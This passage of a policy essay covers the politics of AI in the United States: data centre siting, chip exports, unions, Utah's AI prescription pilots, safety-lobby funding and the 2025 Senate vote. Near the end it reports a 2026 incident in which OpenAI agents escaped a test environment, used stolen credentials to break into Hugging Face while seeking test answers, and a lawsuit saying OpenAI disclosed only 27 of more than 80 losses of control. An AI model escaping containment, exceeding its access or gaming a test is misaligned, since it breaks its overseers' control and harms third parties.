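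The proposed ban is unlikely to pass while the President wants more building and 15 Democratic senators have just voted for faster permits. It may still affect what other bills contain, because companies that fear a ban have more reason to accept a charge. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reports that Google and Microsoft backed a separate House bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands* reports that this bill would only require state regulators to *consider* making data centres of 100 megawatts or more pay for grid upgrades. Technology companies would rather face the same rules as other large power users, so their support for a mild bill is weak evidence of how they would treat a strict one.

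### Chip exports

Compute owners are also fighting over where they may sell chips, and the industry is split on this. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train frontier models, wants to sell to China. The United States has restricted such sales since October 2022. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. A few months later it allowed sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent.

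Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that a ban pushes Chinese developers towards Chinese chips and gives rivals such as Huawei a protected market in which to improve. He also argues that the world will go on depending on American technology if China's engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose a ban too, since China could be one of its largest markets.

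Many security officials and members of both parties think the opposite. China has plenty of engineers and electricity but is mainly short of advanced chips. Chips sold to a Chinese cloud company can also end up serving the armed forces. Anthropic agrees, and in January 2026 Dario Amodei compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. This position fits the company's safety argument, because a large American lead would leave more room to slow down. It also fits its commercial interest, because chips that go to China do not go to Anthropic's suppliers and may strengthen its competitors.

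That commercial interest was more obvious in the fight over the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips for their own data centres, supported it, while Nvidia and the White House opposed it. The support for the act was close to Yandle's alliance, with national security as the moral cause and two buyers who wanted priority access to chips.

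The Senate included the measure in its version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2026, an annual bill that Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators removed it before the bill became law in December 2025, but kept limits on American investment in Chinese technology. The curb on exports had bipartisan backing and support from some of the richest companies in the world, but it lost to one company and a friendly President. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, by a wide margin, a bill that would let Congress block individual chip sales. The argument continued in early December 2026, when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on China and AI chips (noted alongside CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, 2026).

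The two contests affect each other. If towns and states reject enough data centre sites, American customers will have fewer places to put chips, and Nvidia will have a stronger argument for selling them abroad.

### Would fewer data centres make AI safer?

Companies need very large numbers of chips to train frontier models and more to run them. The case for siting limits as a safety measure is that less computing power means slower progress, which gives researchers more time to make models reliable and lawmakers more time to act. The limits also slow every company in the country at once, which matters because, as in the earlier example of two companies and a pause, each may be willing to slow down only if its competitor does too.

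The size of the delay depends on how fast computing power is growing. Suppose that it doubles every year, and that siting limits leave the country with a fraction q less than it would otherwise have had. The industry then reaches any given level late by

t = log₂(1 / (1 − q)) years

| Computing power lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 11% | 2 months |
| 25% | 5 months |
| 45% | 10 months |

Even if every project in Goldman's exposed states disappeared and the country lost 45 per cent of its computing power, the delay would be less than a year. That is an extreme case, since much of the country's capacity already exists. A limit that lowers the rate of growth has a larger effect over time. If computing power grew by 60 per cent a year instead of doubling, the industry would be about one year behind after three years. A year's delay could be useful, but it would achieve little unless governments or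 developers used the time.

The opposing answer is that companies will build elsewhere. Heinrich told E&E News, for *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*, that a moratorium would "simply push them to the places with the lowest standards", probably to the communities least able to push back. He was talking about pollution and power, and he had a political reason to oppose a ban because he was promoting his own bill. But the same reasoning applies to safety. A model trained in another state is just as dangerous, and one trained abroad may be harder for American regulators to inspect and easier for a foreign government to steal. Washington could block the move abroad, since American export rules decide which countries can receive the best chips, but it is currently relaxing those rules.

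Raising the cost of data centres would probably change even less than limiting their number. Chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and an extra $3.5 billion a year across the whole industry will not stop the richest companies. It might discourage smaller ones, which would leave frontier AI in fewer hands. A company short of computing power also has to choose between training its next model, serving customers and testing for safety, and zoning rules do not protect safety testing.

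Whether opponents can hold back the owners of computing power may depend on how widely restrictions apply. A ban in one county moves the building to the next county. Restrictions in Texas, Ohio and Georgia together would be harder to avoid, because few sites have the land, a willing government and enough power for a gigawatt-scale data centre. The evidence so far suggests that opposition delays construction by months and does not affect how developers test or release their models.

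Siting could affect safety more directly if states asked developers for safety tests or outside audits in return for land, permits or tax relief. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres alone may cost the state close to $3.3 billion, so the state has something to bargain with. The conditions Hinojosa has named cover water, electricity, air and property rights, but do not mention AI models.

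## Will workers who lose jobs to AI organise against it?

Construction workers gain jobs from data centres, but AI threatens the work of many writers, programmers and call-centre staff, and part of the work of doctors. How well these workers can resist depends more on how well organised they were beforehand than on how many jobs they lose. Unions with contracts have won limits on how employers use AI. Doctors can rely on laws that reserve prescribing for them, though states can waive those laws, as Utah has. Most programmers and office staff have neither a union contract nor a licence. People who have already lost their jobs are the hardest to organise, because they no longer share a workplace or have an employer to strike against.

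### How many jobs AI has taken

In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The economists also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, up from 212,000 in their early June estimate.

The difference between these numbers does not show that AI has created jobs overall. The 208,000 counts only cuts that companies announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out unfilled vacancies and teams that shrank as people left. Mills Rodrigo (2026) writes in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that employers have begun to use AI to justify cutting labour costs, so the figure may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway. The 319,000 is an estimate of growth above a trend, and each of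 those jobs ends when the building is finished.

The announced layoffs average about 5,000 a month. In June, Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that much of the loss is never announced. Announcements also vary widely from month to month. In May 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts that employers blamed on AI, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but it recorded only 1,265 in October.

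Hidden job losses are harder to organise around than a factory closure, which leaves hundreds of people who know one another with the same grievance on the same day. A hiring freeze mostly hurts people who would otherwise have been hired, and they never find out that they would have been. Unemployment among young technology workers is now higher than among technology workers overall, but a graduate who gets no reply to an application cannot tell whether AI was the reason.

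### Unions that can strike

A union can win terms on AI if a strike would cost the employer more than the terms would. Let L be the employer's loss in each week of a strike, T the number of weeks that members can hold out, and K the cost to the employer of what they want. The employer does better to agree when

L × T > K

Suppose a strike costs a company $10 million a week, members can last 20 weeks, and their terms on AI would cost the company $150 million. The strike would cost $200 million, so the company should agree. But if AI can do 40 per cent of the strikers' work, the weekly loss falls to $6 million and the strike costs only $120 million, so the company can wait for it to end. Workers therefore have the most bargaining power over AI before it can do much of their work.

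Screenwriters acted early. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), struck for nearly five months in 2023. The studios were unwilling to negotiate on AI when the strike began, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The contract that ended it set these terms, as the WGA and WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* explain:

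- A company cannot require a writer to use AI software, though a writer may choose to if the company consents.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- AI does not count as a writer, so a company cannot use an AI-generated script to reduce a writer's pay or credit.

The rule on pay and credit matters most for jobs. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, so without this rule a studio could generate a poor draft with AI and hire a writer to "rewrite" it at the lower rate. The contract does not stop studios from using AI or hiring fewer writers, but it removes one way to save money with AI.

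The Writers Guild's 2023 contract left open whether studios could let AI developers train models on writers' scripts, though the union reserved the right to argue that this was prohibited. According to WGA West's *Know Your Rights*, the terms of the 2023 and 2026 contracts now include written notice to the union about the use of scripts to train commercial AI systems, including any payment to writers.

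Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for only three days in October 2024, returning to work once employers had offered a raise of about 62 per cent over six years. In early 2025 they settled the dispute over automation with a contract that bars fully automated terminals and lets employers bring in semi-automated cranes only if they guarantee jobs alongside them. The difference in length between the two strikes fits the formula, because a closed port stops cargo at once, whereas a studio can keep showing programmes it has already made.

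According to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026), the writers' and actors' unions both agreed four-year contracts in 2026, instead of the usual three, without having to strike. The actors' leaders say that theirs protects members against synthetic performers created with AI. More than 90 per cent of those voting approved the actors' deal, but only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted. A union can bargain effectively with few active members, because the contract and the threat of a strike cover everyone.

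### Professions with a legal monopoly

Doctors and lawyers rarely need to strike, because the law bars anyone without a licence from practising. An AI company that wants to prescribe medicines must persuade a government to change or waive the law before it can compete on price.

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with the power to waive state rules temporarily for companies testing AI. The state used this power in an agreement made on 6 January 2026 with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. The chatbot confirms a patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. It can then send the renewal to a pharmacy or pass the patient to a doctor. It covers about 190 medicines, none of which are controlled substances.

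The state's medical licensing board, which advises on who may practise, learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinical decision, because a patient's condition, side effects or other medicines may have changed. The state refused the next day. In Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that a doctor was still checking every renewal and that the board's role was only advisory. They also told the members that they should have agreed their letter in a public meeting. The board's chair, Alan Smith, summed up the state's message as "And no, you don't have a say in it", according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

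Doctors did gain some influence over the details. The state removed several medicines from Doctronic's list, including one for irregular heartbeats. In March it had given a waiver to a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants (Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026)). Under that waiver, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must review the first 250 requests before a pharmacy receives them, and their agreement with the AI must exceed 98 per cent. Doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99 per cent.

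Doctors learned about an earlier pilot from the news, but a third company, Nolla Health, worked with the medical board on the design of its pilot before launching. Its AI may issue first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments, whereas the earlier pilots allowed only renewals. Utah allowed this nine months after it first let AI renew prescriptions. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next group, doctors review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them, and later they will check only a weekly sample. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

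Supporters of the pilots say that doctors are protecting their incomes. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, told Perrone that whoever goes first would face opposition from "economic interests" and worries about jobs. Doctors do have money at stake, because a doctor who checks only one renewal in 20 can cover 20 times as many patients, and a clinic may then need fewer doctors. But Smith's objection about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, is medical, and the state's changes to the list suggest that some medical concerns were sound. Public Citizen, a consumer group with no medical jobs to defend, also called for the suspension.

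The medical profession is also divided. A doctor co-founded Doctronic, another advises Nolla, and two of Utah's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's programme (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The 163,000-member American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors, which protects patients and also keeps doctors employed.

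State law governs licences, so an AI company can start in the most permissive state and use its results there to persuade others. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a Cicero template. But a state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has indicated it will take a hands-off approach under the current administration, but a later administration could enforce the law more strictly.

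### Why American unions disagree

The unions most exposed to AI have not persuaded the rest of the American labour movement to oppose it, mainly because the building trades are doing so well from data centre construction. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction spending was nearly 8 per cent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo. Data centre spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

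Construction workers need a new project whenever one ends, so a moratorium on data-centre construction would threaten their next job even if it spared their current one. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and, in April, a labour agreement for a data-centre campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Construction unions have since led campaigns against state and national moratoriums, and labour unions welcomed the federal permitting act in December.

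The American Federation of Teachers has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Bernie Sanders unveiled his bill for a national moratorium on data-centre construction, but later said that the union did not support a moratorium. The partnership gives teachers some say in how schools use AI. It may also discourage the union from publicly opposing these companies, though Weingarten's position on data centres does not prove that it has.

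Unions that represent office workers and nurses are more hostile. In August 2026 Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, argued in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centres if it wants to keep using online services. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* that labour must unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the flight attendants' union back Sanders's bill, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026).

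A union federation that includes both electricians and office workers struggles to take a strong position on data centres, and leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation, have been reluctant to side with local opponents. The electricians' gains are also easier to see than the office workers' losses, because electricians are earning money from data centres now, while many office workers face a loss that may come in several years or not at all.

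### Programmers and office staff

Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Few people in these occupations belong to a union. About one in ten American employees does, and the share is lower in private companies. Without a union, these workers have no collective contract to renegotiate and no strike pay, a selective incentive that would keep members together during a dispute.

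They would also find it harder than dockworkers to build a union now. AI can already do much of a programmer's or support agent's work, which lowers the cost of a strike to the employer. Programmers who use AI well may expect to keep their jobs and earn more, so their interests differ from those of colleagues who will lose their jobs. Many also own shares in their employers, and those shares often rise when the companies cut staff.

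A recession may cause more people to lose their jobs and make them harder to organise. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the bank's economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation. Goldman expects hiring and firing both to stay low through 2027, with AI displacing more workers in later years (Cameron 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). If the layoffs come in a recession, employers will have plenty of applicants to replace strikers, and workers will have less savings to live on. But unemployed programmers can still vote, so their anger is more likely to affect elections than labour contracts.

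### What industrial robots did to voting

Earlier automation offers some evidence about how workers who lose jobs to AI might vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voting in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They could not just compare people by their current jobs, because a welder who lost a factory job to a robot and became a security guard would look safe from automation.

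They therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before the robots arrived, based on who used to work in which occupation. In simplified form, one person's exposure is

exposure = (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …) × R

where p is the probability that the person would have held a given job, a is how easily robots can do that job, and R is how quickly the country was adopting robots at the time. Take a man with a 60 per cent chance of having been a machine operator, a job with a score of 0.8, and a 40 per cent chance of having been a driver, with a score of 0.3. The sum in brackets is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6. If R is 2, his exposure is 1.2, even if he now works as a security guard.

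People more exposed to automation gave more support to radical-right parties. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for other explanations, such as hostility to immigration and worries about social status. So people can respond politically to automation without joining any organisation, and they may vote for parties that don't promise to control the technology.

The precedent only partly applies to AI. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while AI threatens the jobs of many graduates in offices, who have tended to vote differently from factory workers. American voters who are uneasy about AI can instead vote against data centres.

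### AI and work in 33 parliaments

What politicians offer these voters also matters. Researchers who study automation have usually expected workers to lose jobs first and then demand compensation, such as unemployment benefits. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) tests whether politics is following that course with AI, using 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search for words about AI and automation picked out 19,411 speeches. A language model that was not told the speaker's party classified 5,317 of these as being about AI and work, or about one in 285 of the full collection. Its relevance labels matched a person's on 97.8 per cent of 538 speeches, and it matched a second person's labels on 85.8 per cent of 190 deliberately difficult ones.

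The model also recorded what each speaker wanted done. A speech could contain more than one response.

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure, a national AI strategy | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, worker voice, limits on surveillance, moratoriums, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
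| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Compensation was rare everywhere, perhaps because few people can yet clearly blame AI for losing their jobs. Parties disagreed more about whether AI is good for workers. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while 80 to 86 per cent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally, but still favoured enablement over restriction.

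Radical-right parties gained votes from people exposed to robots, but they have not taken up the cause of workers exposed to AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind. Parties in government were also more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, after allowing for ideology, country and year. This comparison cannot show that taking office changes a party's view, but it is a reason for caution about relying on Democrats' campaign promises about AI.

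The largest group of calls for regulation, 36.1 per cent, concerned copyright, the media and creative work. Safeguards against job losses made up 27.2 per cent, and the control of workers by algorithms 13.0 per cent. Writers, performers and publishers were already organised, whereas most people managed by scheduling software were not. This fits the idea that existing organisation matters more than the number of people affected, although publishers and record companies also lobby for copyright.

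The study measures what politicians say, and many speeches lead to no law. The subject of AI and work remains minor, though Chueri and Törnberg find that it rose from about 0.2 per cent of speeches in 2023 to nearly 0.6 per cent in early 2026. The speeches studied end before the American elections of November 2026 and before any large wave of layoffs. The researchers think demands for compensation could grow if such a wave comes.

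### What workers want and what it means for frontier models

American unions mainly want more power to bargain. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026 with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them win protection. They point out that union contracts already limit surveillance and protect some workers against displacement, and they want Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union. An earlier paper in the series called for stronger unemployment insurance, a kind of compensation that members of parliament rarely mention.

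These demands mostly bind employers, and few would change how a company trains or releases a frontier model.

| What workers ask for | Who must change | Likely effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining before an employer brings in AI | Employers | Slower sales to some customers |
| Notice when an employer uses AI | Employers | Almost none |
| Retraining and better unemployment insurance | Governments and employers | None |
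| Limits on surveillance and on replacing staff | Employers | Lower demand for some products |
| Notice or payment when developers train on members' work | Studios and developers | More expensive training data |
| A pause on data-centre construction until federal safeguards exist | Compute owners | Less computing power |

Screenwriters' contracts and rules that reserve legal advice for lawyers do nothing about severe harms outside the workplace. A job guarantee may also give union members less reason to care how powerful the next model is.

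The interests of workers and safety advocates overlap most in Sanders's bill, because it would pause the construction of data centres until federal safeguards are in place. A nurses' union can support the bill to protect patients and jobs, and a safety advocate can support it to gain time for testing models. But they may disagree about which safeguards would be enough to end the pause. If Congress passed only workplace protections, the unions might be satisfied, but developers could still release untested models.

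Professions that insist on human review also want some of the same things as safety advocates. Utah's pilots have features that many safety advocates want for frontier models, such as tests with a fixed pass mark, more independence for the AI only after it passes, and officials with the power to stop it. But the pilots test whether an AI agrees with doctors about medicines, not whether the underlying model can deceive its developers or break into computers.

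The fight over federal preemption of state AI rules may bring unions and safety advocates together more often. Arria reports that state legislatures are trying to curb AI surveillance of workers. A broad federal law could remove those protections along with state safety laws for frontier developers, so both groups would have reason to oppose it. But a narrower law that overrode only the rules for developers would leave the workplace protections alone, and the building trades might well support it.

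## Can safety advocates keep their allies together?

Like the unions, safety advocates' other allies have their own aims. Safety advocates have money and expertise but few members whose votes a senator would notice, so they need these allies anyway. Together they have helped stop a major federal bill, but they have not yet agreed on a federal safety law to pass.

### How a safety lobby arose

By Olson's reasoning, hardly anyone should lobby to prevent an AI catastrophe, because people who gave nothing would be protected too.

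Environmental and peace groups have the same difficulty, yet half of the American citizen groups that existed in 1980 had started since 1960. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, surveyed 564 national associations to find out how. Of the citizen groups, which anyone could join, 89 per cent had started with outside money, compared with 34 per cent of groups whose members worked in profit-making business. Few citizen groups relied on selective incentives; only about 15 per cent offered members insurance, for example. Their founders had found patrons instead, and private individuals were the most willing to fund a new group alone. Among groups with support from individuals, 42 per cent had received it as start-up money with no other patron involved, compared with 16 per cent for foundations and 13 per cent for government agencies.

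AI safety follows this pattern closely. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The amounts come from Manifund (2026), a charity funding platform, *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025), and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

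| Organisation | Role | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder | $324.3 million in AI grants listed for 2025, and $240.6 million so far for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funder | $34.3 million in 2025, about $29 million of it for AI |
| Redwood Research | Safety research | More than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Safety research and training | More than $30 million in commitments in 2025 |

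Coefficient Giving's public list leaves out some large grants, including one of $160 million announced in July 2026, so its actual total is higher. Both funders in the table also support FAR.AI. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, many safety groups would lose money at once, though Walker found that most patrons keep supporting the groups they help to start.

Most of this money pays for research. Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, but campaigning goes through separate groups such as Public First. The funding is also tied to the industry's success. Stan (2026) estimates the next wave at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies (*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Safety groups that expect a share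 would have a financial reason to hesitate over a rule that cut those companies' value.

*Resources and Agendas* (2021), which builds on Walker's work, explains that a group's route into politics depends on whether it has a ready base of members or access to patrons. Safety groups have the patrons. Patrons can pay for lawyers and advertisements, but they cannot supply ten thousand parents or union members in a senator's home state, so safety groups have to turn to allies for those.

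### What each ally wants

| Ally | Main aim | What it contributes | What might satisfy it without making frontier models safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | Protecting minors from chatbots and online platforms | Parents, and sympathy in both parties | A law on chatbots for children |
| Unions | Bargaining power over AI at work | Members and endorsements | Workplace protections |
| State officials | Keeping the power to make and enforce their own laws | Governors, and attorneys general who can sue | A federal law that leaves the states alone |
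| Religious leaders | Human dignity, family and work | Congregations and moral authority | Limits on AI companions |
| Populist conservatives | Less power for large technology firms | Republican votes | Protection for children, performers and state powers |
| Consumer groups | Privacy, honest marketing and liability | Lawyers and experience in Washington | Stronger enforcement of consumer law |

Some of these allies share the fear of losing control of AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included Steve Bannon and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Other religious leaders start from different concerns. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025 that AI posed new challenges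 for human dignity, justice and labour.

An alliance can grow large by keeping its aims general. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and one of its founders also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". A union, a church and a safety group can all support that goal without agreeing on whether a developer should need permission to release a model.

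### Ninety-nine to one

These groups' best-known success came in July 2025, when the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House had already passed the bill with the moratorium in it. Microsoft and Meta wanted the moratorium, as did the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

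The moratorium's opponents had different objections. StateScoop reported that more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, warned of losing protections against deepfake scams and discrimination by algorithms. Forty state attorneys general called the measure "irresponsible". Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* notes that seventeen Republican governors also opposed it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the handful of Republican senators who objected spoke of deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. In the House, the populist Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the whole tax bill if the moratorium stayed in. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released letters from hundreds of organisations and elected officials.

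The alliance nearly split on the final weekend. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had campaigned for children's online safety and performers' rights, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor. It would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on unfair business practices, children's online safety and the use of a person's name or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics thought this wording vague enough to start a wave of lawsuits, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Cantwell called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies".

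By the end of 30 June Blackburn had abandoned the deal and was leading the effort to remove the moratorium altogether. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the moratorium, puts the vote at about 4.30 the next morning in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws exaggerates the opposition to it. After the compromise failed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. A few Republican dissenters mattered far more than the other votes, because the tax bill that had contained the moratorium passed the Senate only 51 to 50. Fear of losing control of AI seems to have played little part. But the vote left states free to regulate frontier models, and California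 passed SB 53 that September.

### Why agreeing on a bill is harder

Allies can block a bill for different reasons, but to pass one they must all prefer the same text to current law.

Suppose a coalition has six members, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of liking any given draft. The chance that all six like it is

0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05

or 5 per cent. If two objectors are enough to stop a bill, the chance of stopping it is

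1 − 0.6⁶ − 6 × 0.4 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77 per cent. Real allies bargain over drafts, so their chance of passing something is better than 5 per cent, but each concession to one ally can cost the support of another.

In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn defended the states' right to act until Congress passes preemptive laws on children's safety online, performers' likenesses and privacy. She would therefore let Congress override state laws in exchange for those protections. Many state officials joined the campaign to keep their power to legislate, which they would lose in that trade. Safety advocates could lose SB 53 and get nothing on frontier models in return. Anyone drafting a new preemption bill can try to divide the coalition as Cruz did, by offering one member what it wants most.

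A federal minimum that states may exceed is probably the easiest safety rule for these allies to agree on, since none of them gives anything up. Most AI companies, however, want federal law to replace state laws.

### Accidents that open a window

An accident can make compromise easier by making current law look worse to everyone. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a "policy window" opens when a problem has the public's attention, someone has a solution ready, and the political mood is favourable. Accidents often provide the attention. Thomas Birkland, who studied how disasters change policy, called such accidents focusing events. They are sudden and rare, do harm or reveal the risk of worse, affect a particular place or community, and come to the attention of officials and the public at about the same time. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for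 more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents had escaped from a closed test environment. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

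The Hugging Face break-in was sudden, alarming and a sign that worse might follow, but it affected hardly anyone outside the industry. The agents reached five customer datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services. An oil spill, by contrast, ruins beaches and puts people out of work, and those people then press their representatives for years.

### What followed the break-in

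OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown to prevent catastrophic harm, according to Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers would also have to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026). Two days is very little time to draft such a bill, so Lieu and Moran had probably prepared it earlier, which fits Kingdon's point about having a solution ready. Congress had not passed it by early December.

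In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force in the federal executive branch, asked one of its officials to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Polls taken that autumn found wide support for caution. In late September, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority favoured making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks. A September survey in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

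The break-in can't explain much of the support for these views. In 2025 Gallup had already found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The pollsters asked different questions, so comparing their figures can't show a change, but support at 80 per cent has little room to grow. An accident is more likely to affect how much people care about AI, which few voters named as their top issue in October.

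### The lawsuits of November 2026

State officials acted without waiting for Congress. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. OpenAI had told state investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A company spokesman replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

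Bonta relies on two general laws, a ban on unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance. The fines are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court could count violations differently, and it could make OpenAI give up profits. The larger threat is an order to change how the company tests its models, which could amount to a safety rule for one company without any new legislation. Under the failed compromise of 2025, OpenAI could have argued that such an order placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

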